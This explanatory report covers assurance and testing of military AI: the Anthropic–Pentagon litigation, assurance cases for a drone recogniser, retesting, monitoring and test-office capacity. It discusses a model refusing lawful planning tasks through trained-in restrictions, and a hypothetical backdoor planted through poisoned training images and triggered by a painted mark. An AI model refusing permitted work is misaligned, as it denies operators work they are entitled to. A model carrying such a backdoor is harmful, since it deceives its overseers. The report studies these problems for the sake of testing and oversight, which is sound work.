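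The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses its tools. Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never have a veto over the department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends this view for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but argues that commanders face operational uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

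On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Two courts have since reached different results.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and that the designation under review was unlawful. It also found that Anthropic has no access to its models once they are deployed in national security systems and cannot technically enforce its usage policy there, which matters for testers. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

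The federal appeals court in Washington, which had declined in April to suspend the other designation, upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. As ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, the majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and held that the department reasonably feared the company might change the model's design to block authorised work. The judges didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant under this law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not that kind of risk under the law, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

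The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. It doesn't ban the products across the government.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach any contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, based on three earlier reversals. No decision appears to be public as of late November.

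The Pentagon hasn't softened its view. On 20 November, Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions go beyond the two limits in the California court's findings, and he may have been referring to other versions of the terms.

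NSPM-11 makes the Pentagon's concern a general rule. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* links the rule to the Anthropic dispute and argues that the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what the system may lawfully do. Vinh Nguyen, one of its two contributors, wants Congress to set those limits.

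Testers can check part of the no-disable rule by disconnecting the planning assistant from outside networks, running it for a month and seeing whether it keeps working without a licence check or a message from the supplier. An assistant that runs on the supplier's own computers would fail immediately, and a contract could forbid the supplier to switch it off but could not prevent a shutdown. The force itself must still be able to switch the assistant off.

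Restrictions trained into a model need a different test, because the model can still refuse certain requests when its developer has no access to it after delivery. Testers can measure how often the model refuses lawful planning tasks. Keeping the model at a fixed version prevents the supplier from adding refusals later, although the next version would need the same test.

A supplier's warning that its model is unreliable for some use is also useful, whoever wins in court. The programme office could buy the model for "all lawful uses" and still exclude the use the supplier warned about from its operating conditions until someone has tested it. It should also keep its 200 packets independent of any one supplier. The Pentagon cleared eight suppliers of advanced models for its most highly classified networks in May, up from one, and a force that loses its model to a court ruling or a contract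 dispute will need to test a replacement quickly.

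## Deciding whether to field the system and when to test it again

An official deciding whether to field a planning assistant or a vehicle recogniser receives many test reports, some favourable and some not. For the recogniser, they include an image audit, a recall figure, a list of disguises that worked and the result of a simulated cyber attack. An *assurance case* arranges such results into one argument, so the official can see which claim each result supports and where support is missing.

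### Building the case

The writer starts with the main claim and splits it into smaller ones until a test or a record can support each. "The recogniser works" is too vague to test, but testers can check whether it finds 90% of vehicles on farmland in summer. The writer then explains why the evidence supports each claim, because the inference often depends on an unstated assumption. If the test flights used the force's own vehicles painted as enemy ones, a recall of 92% applies to enemy vehicles only if the two look alike from above.

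In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense also advises writers to list *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might be false, and to answer them. A compact case for the drone might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 6 of the recogniser helps trained crews find enemy vehicles on unarmed reconnaissance flights over one named region, by day, in summer and autumn, with visibility of at least 5 km |
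| Argument | The claim holds if the training images suit those conditions, the recogniser meets its 90% and 1% requirements there, and a crew can still do its job after a cyber attack |
| Evidence | Signed image manifest and label audit. On independent test flights, the recogniser found 920 of 1,000 vehicles and flagged 0.8% of other objects. Under cyber attack, a crew found 81% of vehicles and had its alerts back in 12 minutes |
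| Assumptions | The test vehicles look like the enemy's. The drone carries the same weights, camera and software as in the tests |
| Counter-evidence | The recogniser finds 60% of vehicles in snow. It finds only 55% of the vehicles it would normally detect if the enemy picks the best of three disguises for each. No government inspector has seen the 27,000 images from source C |
| Residual risk | Crews may overlook disguised vehicles, and the model may contain a backdoor |
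| Decision | Approved for six months under the conditions in the claim. No unit may fire on the strength of an alert alone |

The force can avoid the snow problem by not using the recogniser in winter. It can't avoid disguises this way, because the enemy decides when to use them, so that weakness becomes part of the residual risk. The guidebook recommends writing down, before deployment, how much risk is acceptable. The official would do best to do this before seeing the test results, when nobody yet has a reason to decide that 55% is good enough.

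The whole case would fail if a painted mark hid vehicles from version 6 but not from a comparison model that the developer had trained without source C. Someone would probably have planted a backdoor through source C. The approval would then have to end, since the enemy could paint the mark on vehicles anywhere and limiting the approval to another season or region wouldn't help.

### Selective evidence

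The team that writes an assurance case usually wants approval, and omissions can be hard to notice in a well-organised argument. Suppose the recogniser fails in two of the 12 combinations of terrain and season that the programme tests, and the team writes a claim that covers only the other ten. Every statement in the case would be true, but if low sun caused both failures, the same problem could occur in the approved conditions, and the official would have no reason to ask about it.

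A list of tests agreed in advance makes such omissions easier to spot. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that programmes settle what evidence a case needs, and how reviewers will judge it, in a first, preparatory phase. If the plan lists 12 tests and the case reports 10, a reviewer can ask for the other two. Writing defeaters at the same stage commits the team to saying which results would change its mind.

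The reviewer should be independent of the programme, see the raw results and have time to run some tests of their own. In an example from the Department of Defense, experts re-examined an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network after its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but before its flight tests. They worked through how each control action could become unsafe and found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. This is a single case with no comparison group, so the improvement may have come from the method or simply from more people looking.

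Kapusta and colleagues have the system's developers set the criteria by which other people express their confidence in it. The drone's programme office should instead give that job to someone who gains nothing from the drone's approval.

An assurance case can be hard to evaluate even when it is written honestly. The Department of Defense warns that assurance cases take a lot of work, can become intricate, and make overall confidence hard to judge when parts of the argument are subjective. For example, testers can calculate a confidence limit for a result of 920 vehicles out of 1,000, but not for the judgment that source C is probably clean.

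### Proposals for deciding what is enough

Kapusta and colleagues, who work for the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, mainly want to connect reviews that now happen separately. A security team might check a robot for ordinary software flaws without testing it on deceptive images, while a safety board checks its mechanical parts without knowing that such an image could make it move dangerously. The robot could pass both reviews and still have this flaw. The group's framework uses all the evidence to support one claim, that the system, within its defined scope, "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks".

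The framework sets no pass marks and lets programmes choose their own methods. It would help the official responsible for the drone notice that the disguise tests were missing, but it would not help them decide whether 55% was acceptable.

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, start from *technology readiness levels*, which run from 1 for basic principles to 9 for a system proven in operations. A recogniser might reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, after a successful summer flight and still fail in snow. They would therefore add five criteria:

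- alignment with commanders' goals and limits
- justified confidence from testing
- governance, including oversight and version control
- data readiness
- human readiness

A system would have to meet a minimum standard on each criterion, so high recall couldn't compensate for an untrained crew. Browne and Bailey also describe "data readiness" in more detail than the Army engineers who listed it without defining any levels. In one of their examples, a drone's vision model trained only on summer images rates low for winter operations. The criteria still need numbers. Browne and Bailey would also allow a system that only partly meets one criterion to be fielded to meet an urgent need, provided the shortfall is known and someone has planned how to limit the harm.

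Courtney proposes matching scrutiny to risk. Office tools such as chatbots would get an automated check within 72 hours. Mission-support tools, including aids for intelligence analysis, would get a 15-day review when one service wanted to use a model that another had certified. Safety-critical systems, including those for targeting, would need a full assurance case and approval from a joint authority.

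According to Courtney, the services currently do not presume that each other's certifications are valid, because each sets its own standards for sample sizes, statistical methods and attack tests. A common board would address this, but programmes would have an incentive to argue for a lower tier. The recogniser, for example, looks like a mission-support tool while it only helps with reconnaissance, but it belongs in the top tier once artillery officers use its alerts to choose targets, even though the model is the same.

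No armed force appears to have tried any of these proposals on a real programme. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that practical use would require more detail, while Browne and Bailey argue that their framework is feasible because suitable test tools already exist. Courtney gives no cost estimate. He expects the services to resist losing control of certification, and suggests returning it to them if the joint board misses its own deadlines during its first 18 months.

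The drone's programme office could combine the proposals, using the five criteria to check its assurance case for missing claims and the tiers to decide who reviews it.

### Where the legal review fits

If the force arms the drone, its lawyers need to review the weapon before anyone uses it. Among other things, they ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether a force can direct it at a specific military target. For a missile that relies on the recogniser, the answer to the second question depends on test results. The lawyers should therefore see the test plan early enough to add to it, and give their opinion after seeing the results.

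The lawyers need more detail than the overall false-positive rate. Suppose the recogniser wrongly flags 100 of 10,000 other objects, which just meets its 1% requirement. If 60 of those 100 are tractors and the flight passed over 200 tractors, the recogniser mistakes 30% of tractors for enemy vehicles. Tractors usually have civilians in them, so the lawyers need error rates for each type of object as well as for each terrain and season. They also need to know how often crews working at a realistic pace reject false alerts, how long a crew has to cancel a strike, and what the missile does if it loses its radio link.

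These results apply only to the use the testers examined. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If the armed drone's crew switched from choosing each target to monitoring the recogniser's choices, earlier evidence of how well they rejected false alerts would no longer apply to their job. The lawyers would have to review the system again, even if the model's weights hadn't changed.

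A favourable review also doesn't make every later strike lawful. The commander still has to judge each attack, including the likely harm to civilians.

### Which changes require which tests

Kapusta and colleagues recommend reassessing a system at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone identifies a possible risk that nobody had anticipated. The force can save work by deciding in advance which evidence each change affects.

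| Change | Evidence that may still hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New training images, not yet used | All results for the model in service | Origin, labels, coverage and signs of poisoning |
| New weights | Network security and much of the crew's training | Recall and false alerts on independent data, disguises, the converted model on the drone, and a sample of flights |
| New camera | Data checks and the model's scores on images from the old camera | Every stage from the camera onwards, including haze and dirt |
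| New region | Most cyber results | Whether the images cover its terrain and vehicles, recall and false alerts there, and the number of alerts crews must check |
| New mission, such as directing artillery | Recall in the same conditions | Crew decisions, delay before an alert appears, cyber attacks on the new connection, and the legal review |
| New alert display | The model's scores on stored images | Crew performance, alert delay and security of the new code |
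| New enemy disguise | Recall on undisguised vehicles | Disguise tests, followed by the residual risk |

An office that tracks only equipment changes would miss an adversary's new disguise, because the drone itself has not changed. Intelligence officers therefore also need a way to trigger a test.

Good software design can reduce retesting. In *code isolation*, engineers separate critical software from the rest, so that a flaw in a minor component can't affect the critical parts. The Department of Defense expects that most non-critical changes will then not need extensive testing, although isolation costs more at the start and requires a modular design. If the drone's developer isolated the map display, a new colour scheme wouldn't require another recall test. Isolation helps much less with retraining, because the recogniser's weights work together, and training on snow scenes can change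 its answers in summer.

### Monthly updates and reused evidence

Testing every update from scratch soon becomes impractical. Showing that the recogniser misses fewer than 0.1% of convoys takes 2,995 passes without a failure, so testing 12 monthly updates would take 35,940 passes a year, or about 98 a day. Testers who made five passes a day would still be working on the first update when the developer released the 20th.

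If the drone saved its video from the first 2,995 passes, testers could run each new version on that footage instead of repeating the flights. At two minutes a pass, they would have about 100 hours of video, which several computers could process overnight. This works because the recogniser doesn't affect where the drone flies. If it steered the drone towards suspected vehicles, a new version might send it on a different route, which the old footage wouldn't cover.

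The footage becomes less useful as enemy vehicles change and the developer learns which scenes cause trouble. The test agency could add 100 new passes a month and retire some old ones. If the system had no failures, those 100 passes alone would support only the claim that its failure rate is below about 3%. Any stronger claim would still depend on the old footage, so the assurance case should explain why that footage still resembles current missions.

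Testers can also use the footage for *regression tests*, which check whether an update has broken something that used to work. Suppose version 6 finds 920 of 1,000 recorded vehicles and the update finds 925. The update may have found 35 vehicles that version 6 missed, but missed 30 that version 6 found. If 24 of those 30 were parked beside buildings, the update has a new weakness in towns, even though it finds more vehicles overall. Neither replay nor regression testing is likely to reveal a new backdoor, so someone has to check the new training images for each update.

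The Pentagon's counter-drone memo of September 2026 applies the idea of reuse to weapons by barring repeat safety reviews when nothing material has changed. The ban applies only if the system, its configuration and its use are all the same as in the earlier review, according to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

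A joint task force will hold technical data, common hazard assessments and approved safety measures for these reviews, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. One service can then find out what another has already examined. Components must also share completed legal reviews. Under a corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, these go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

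A similar rule would suit the recogniser if "configuration" included its weights. A second service could then accept the first service's review of version 6 for the same kind of flight, but would need more evidence for version 7. The programme office would still have to decide whether the new weights created a new risk, and could assume they did until the regression and disguise tests suggested otherwise.

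The memo also puts pressure on approvers. Besides the signed reasons required for each refusal, senior officials must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". If an approver doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office, according to ExecutiveGov. This pressure makes sense when hostile drones are flying over a base, but it could lead officials to approve doubtful systems to avoid an argument. A force that adopted these rules for AI should require written reasons for approvals as well as refusals, and an assurance case would provide them.

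### Noticing that the recogniser has got worse

Testing continues after fielding because many serious failures are too rare to appear beforehand. The Department of Defense recommends monitoring fielded systems continuously, testing them regularly in realistic scenarios and having red teams attack them. Courtney would add quarterly joint reviews and yearly updates of each assurance case. With monthly retraining and only yearly updates, the drone's assurance case could describe a model that the developer had already replaced 11 times.

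Suppose the force wants to know whether recall has fallen from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. A standard approximation gives the number of vehicles it needs:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the force's targets of a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall. With 69 vehicles, the monitoring team should raise the alarm if the recogniser misses 12 or more. The chance of a false alarm is then about 4%, and the chance of detecting the fall is about 75%. Both differ slightly from the targets because the formula is approximate and misses come in whole numbers. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, would take about 250 vehicles.

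A single flight may pass over 100 enemy vehicles, but the team can count a vehicle towards the 69 only if it knows from another source that the vehicle was there, whether or not the recogniser flagged it. A missed vehicle produces no alert, so nobody has a reason to look for it. If the number of correct alerts per flight falls from 90 to 80, the recogniser may have got worse or the enemy may have moved some vehicles. A team that counted only vehicles with confirmed alerts would calculate a recall of 100% however many the recogniser had missed.

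Reviewers could search randomly chosen video for vehicles the recogniser missed, but they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose a flight passes over 80 vehicles that are easy to see and 20 that are hard. The recogniser finds 76 of the easy ones and 4 of the hard ones, so its true recall is 80%. Reviewers find all the easy vehicles but only 5 of the hard ones, including one that the recogniser also found. The recogniser found 77 of the 85 vehicles they verified, so they would calculate a recall of 91% and not notice that it had fallen to 80%.

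Ground patrols or other sensors could confirm vehicles independently of the recogniser's alerts, but at perhaps five a week, reaching 69 would take almost 14 weeks. If the model were updated monthly, those vehicles would be spread over several versions. The force could also park its own vehicles at recorded positions under the flight path. This would give quick and reliable counts, but only for vehicles hidden by its own soldiers rather than by the enemy.

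In the meantime, the team can watch for changes in the brightness of the images, the recogniser's scores or the share of alerts that crews reject. These indicators don't measure recall, but the team can treat a sudden change in any of them as a signal to start checking video.

### Runtime limits and withdrawal

Software can enforce some of the limits in an approval. In *runtime assurance*, a simple program with predictable behaviour monitors a more complex system and can switch it to a safe state. The Department of Defense describes this method for autonomous systems, but a version could work on the reconnaissance drone. A small program would check the drone's position, the date and the reported visibility against the approved conditions, and warn the crew if any fell outside them.

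A warning is probably better than switching the alerts off, because at a visibility of 2 km the recogniser still found 84% of vehicles in the haze test, whereas crews in the cyber example found 50% by eye in ordinary conditions. If the recogniser could fire a missile without a person deciding to, the program should block the launch.

Runtime assurance uses some of the drone's computing power, and the monitoring program needs testing too. The Department of Defense also considers it a significant challenge to define the boundary of safe operation and check it in real time. The program can easily check whether the drone is in the approved region, but not whether the enemy has started using a new kind of netting.

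The force also needs to decide in advance what would suspend or end an approval and who gives the order. Twelve misses among 69 verified vehicles could suspend it until testers found the cause, while evidence of a backdoor would end it immediately. The approval should lapse after six months unless someone signs a new one. Crews need regular practice at searching by eye, or commanders may hesitate to withdraw a faulty recogniser because nobody can work without it.

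## Whether military test organisations can do the work

An armed force could require independent test flights, disguise tests and a simulated cyber attack for every AI system it buys, and still have nobody free to carry them out. Assessing the recogniser requires several things that a rule alone can't provide.

| What the assessor needs | What could happen to the recogniser without it |
|---|---|
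| Independence from the programme | A tester who works for the programme manager leaves out the snow flights |
| Access to data and the model | Nobody can check whether the test images were also training images |
| Skilled staff | Testers report 99% accuracy without noticing that most alerts are false |
| Computing power | Replaying 100 hours of saved video takes weeks instead of a night |
| Realistic ranges | Every test vehicle stands in the open on dry ground |
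| Power to delay fielding | Testers find a serious fault, and the squadron gets the drone anyway |

### Independence and the power to delay

The main independent check in the United States is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). By law, it approves the operational test plans of major weapon programmes. It oversees tests but mostly doesn't run them, because the Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test organisations.

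Smaller or faster purchases can fall outside this oversight. The *middle tier of acquisition* is a quick route for prototypes and rapid fielding, and DOT&E has no explicit duty to oversee it. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), DOT&E's oversight list in February 2026 included only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on this route. If the force bought the drone this way, a service's own testers would probably assess it without DOT&E oversight. DOT&E staff told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that the services could use the route to avoid tests required by law, though GAO did not report that any service had done so.

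DOT&E's staff are also less senior than they were. A reorganisation in 2025 abolished its senior deputy director posts, whose holders had roughly the standing of a two-star general when dealing with the services. Lower-ranking officers now do the deputies' work on top of their own. A junior official may find it harder to insist on winter test flights when a general wants the drone by October.

The people who promote military AI, oversee its early tests and can waive some of its rules now all answer to one official, whose roles could conflict. In August 2025, the Pentagon moved its AI office, CDAO, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Under Secretary's organisation also oversees developmental testing, and the January 2026 strategy gave it the board that can waive non-statutory requirements. According to War on the Rocks, the President's June memorandum requires assurance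 but doesn't name an office to do it or direct any money to it.

### How deep was the cut to the test office?

Secretary Hegseth ordered the reorganisation of the Pentagon's testing office on 27 May 2025. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the deployment of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). The order ended contractor support within seven days, although the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days.

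Published figures for the cut vary because they start from different totals. A defence official counted 94 staff before the order, including 12 military personnel, and the order allowed 46, a cut of 51%. Later press reports give a fall from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30, or 76%. The official table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists fewer positions at the start:

| Authorised civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
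|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

On these figures, the office lost 66% of its civilian positions at first and was still 49% smaller in January 2026. The 126 may include positions that the table leaves out. Cyber assessment has almost as many positions as before the cuts, but air warfare has fewer than half. DOT&E might therefore be better able to oversee the simulated attack on the drone's ground station than the test of whether the recogniser finds vehicles from the air. The office also closed a directorate that handled emerging technologies.

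The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Some programmes left because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so the staff cuts don't explain the whole drop. The remaining staff still have more to do, because the number of listed programmes per civilian position rose from about 3.0 before the cuts (265 / 89) to 3.8 in January 2026 (173 / 45). These ratios understate the change for staff who were given programmes in unfamiliar fields. Some staff told GAO this had happened to them, and mentioned electronic warfare as one area where expertise was missing.

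GAO found that ending the contracts also made it hard for staff to get test data for about two months, and that cuts to secure offices made classified work harder. GAO says the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but concludes that it limits how widely and deeply the office can oversee testing. Staff told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, though GAO confirmed no case of this.

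The department has published little to support the claimed savings, so they are hard to weigh against that risk. In an August 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify the decision. DOT&E also missed the deadline for a report to Congress on how the reorganisation had affected testing, and had still not submitted it by May 2026.

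Outsiders can now see less of the office's work. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, which had described faults in major weapons. The Pentagon fears that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The worry is plausible, since an enemy could benefit from knowing that a drone performs badly in snow. But the law requires the office to publish the reports online, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Withholding particular details would have protected the most sensitive findings while leaving the rest open to public scrutiny.

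### What GAO found in ten AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon applies its responsible-AI policy. Its survey covered ten projects, each from a different part of the department. The department had reported 378 projects by February 2026, but officials thought the true number was probably higher.

The survey found four projects with no requirements that matched the responsible-AI tenets, six whose teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and three with uncertain monitoring. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the other seven respondents expected continuous monitoring, and that nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to.

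The six projects with known risks are not necessarily the worst, because a team that hadn't looked for risks could truthfully report none. Any team that tested the recogniser in snow and against disguises would have risks to report. It would be more useful to know what tests the other four teams had run.

GAO cautions against generalising from so few projects. Even if it had picked the ten at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The survey is better at showing that a problem exists, because at least four projects had no matching requirements. However, respondents described their own projects, and the survey didn't test whether any of the systems worked. It ran from June to August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy, so it can't show whether the push for speed made things better or worse, although GAO updated its project summaries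 to March 2026.

CDAO's Responsible AI Division, whose tasks include building trust through testing and monitoring, had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to help the department's components solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because the division was busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Officials at four components said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that period.

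Three people can write guidance for 378 projects but can't assess them. If each project took one person a week, the three would need 126 weeks to assess every project once, and many of the models would have changed by then. Under the policy, the components do most of the work and are expected to have their own AI testers. If they do have them, the division's size matters less.

The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs. A GAO representative told NPR, in the story KJZZ carried, that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October. CDAO officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the office's restructuring.

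DoW Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026), dated 29 June, opened a follow-up evaluation of earlier AI recommendations. It is unclear whether the follow-up has finished. It may concern the two recommendations in DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025), which examined how CDAO governs and buys AI. When the 2025 report came out, CDAO had completed one recommendation and agreed to act on the other.

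### Skills, data, computers and ranges

The Pentagon can't easily count the people it has who could test the recogniser, because it hasn't fully defined its AI workforce. GAO recommended that it define this workforce and set a timeline for doing so. Officials planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said they needed more money, and the recommendation was still open in September 2025. New staff also take time to become useful, because a security clearance takes most of a year, according to War on the Rocks. It also reports that the Responsible AI Division lost people to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order in 2026, while it was building clearer test procedures.

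Access to data depends on contracts. The department often can't use data from its own operations to train AI because it didn't secure the rights, according to War on the Rocks. The drone's crews could film thousands of vehicles in snow, and the force might still need the supplier's permission to retrain the model on the footage. In a 2026 review of how federal agencies buy AI, GAO lists concerns that suppliers may train models on flawed data and that models may get worse over time.

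Test organisations also wait a long time for computing power. War on the Rocks reports that accrediting the Pentagon's own computing facilities takes six to 18 months, or more than two years if they are classified or complex. Testing a small image recogniser needs little computing power, so the delay affects the planning assistant more, particularly if testers must run a large language model on secret reports.

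The drone's testers can use an ordinary training area with snow, some vehicles and permission to fly instead of the AI test range that the White House has proposed. It would be harder to find a place where several hundred agents could attack a realistic network without reaching the internet.

The Pentagon has good testing tools. CDAO (2024) describes a programme that develops publicly available software for testing AI, and the evaluation harness requested in March 2026 would add more. Such software reduces the hours each test takes, but a person still has to recognise that a recall figure from summer flights doesn't apply in January. A smaller test office has fewer people to notice when that judgement has been missed.

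### Capacity in the United Kingdom, Australia and Europe

Evidence from other countries differs in kind from the US evidence, so it can't be used to rank countries. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes how the ministry is building up AI governance, risk management and training, but this is the ministry's account of its own progress. GAO's criticisms of the Pentagon show that an outside audit can give a different picture. A buyer of the drone would want to know how many British testers have examined a vision model and how often they have stopped one.

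Australia has had such an audit, but it covered security authorisation rather than AI testing. A force whose security assessors lacked mandatory documents might also struggle to assess a model's training data, though that work requires different skills.

In Europe, the Dutch experiment on poisoned images of military vehicles shows that at least one defence research organisation has the expertise to attack a recogniser. But expertise wasn't enough, because its researchers lacked a large, representative military dataset. The European Defence Agency can recommend test methods, but each country has to find its own testers.

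### Is testing what causes the delay?

Hegseth argues for less oversight on the grounds that late weapons endanger troops more than imperfect ones. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. The argument has merit, since a crew without the recogniser may miss a convoy today, while a fault in it may never matter. Critics of the Pentagon's test capacity partly agree. War on the Rocks considers the removal of many old barriers overdue.

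The argument assumes that testing causes much of the delay. In June 2025, the expected time to deliver a first capability averaged about 12 years across 79 major American weapons programmes, up from 10 years in 2019. Programmes often blame problems found in testing, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) compares testing to a "canary in the coal mine". On this account, programmes start with unrealistic plans and testing reveals this years later, so cancelling tests would leave the underlying problem in place.

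GAO recommends involving testers from the start, testing in repeated short cycles, using detailed computer models of the system and continually asking users what they need. The Pentagon's policies largely omit these practices for the two routes that account for most weapons spending. The department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part. The Navy rejected one, on getting continuous input from users, because its policy already tells programmes to work with fleet operators, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) adds in its subtitle that requiring mature technologies could enable rapid delivery.

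Cutting testers can itself make testing slow. Suppose a test agency receives four AI systems a month on average and can test five. If requests arrive irregularly and tests vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from request to result:

1 / (tests possible per month − requests per month) = 1 / (5 − 4) = 1 month

If the agency loses 16% of its capacity and can test only 4.2 systems a month, the average time rises to 1 / (4.2 − 4) = 5 months. In the earlier example of the snow update, testing first was better only if it took less than a third of the time the update stayed current. For an update that stays current for six months, the limit is two months, which only the fully staffed agency meets. The shortage of testers would then give commanders a good reason to skip the test.

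The case for rigorous testing also has a gap in its evidence, because GAO found a higher risk of undetected faults but did not count them. Rigour has a practical benefit even where no disaster would occur. War on the Rocks points out that operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then stop using it. Delivering a drone six months early is of little use if its crews switch off the alerts.

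Better records could settle part of this dispute. Suppose the drone enters service 100 days late, after 20 days of waiting for testers, 20 days of test flights and 60 days of repairing a loose camera mount that the flights revealed. Someone who blames testing would count all 100 days. Skipping the tests would avoid that delay but leave the squadron with the loose mount. Hiring more testers could save up to 20 days and still catch the fault. The department would need to record the cause of each day's delay, what crews failed to find while they waited for the drone, and the severity of each fault that testing caught.

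A study would also need to compare faults in service between systems with and without independent oversight. The middle tier seems suitable, with 15 overseen efforts and about 95 others, but those numbers are too small for simply comparing how many had a serious fault. If 10% of overseen programmes and 20% of the rest had one, a study would need about 200 programmes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counting faults per thousand hours of use would give more information from fewer programmes.

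The comparison could still mislead, because DOT&E may choose to oversee the riskiest programmes, which would have more faults however good the oversight was. A fairer comparison would be between programmes that lost oversight only because the office ran short of staff and similar programmes that kept it. Outside researchers can't make that comparison while the annual reports are closed to them and nobody has published why each programme left the list, so GAO or the Inspector General would have to do it.
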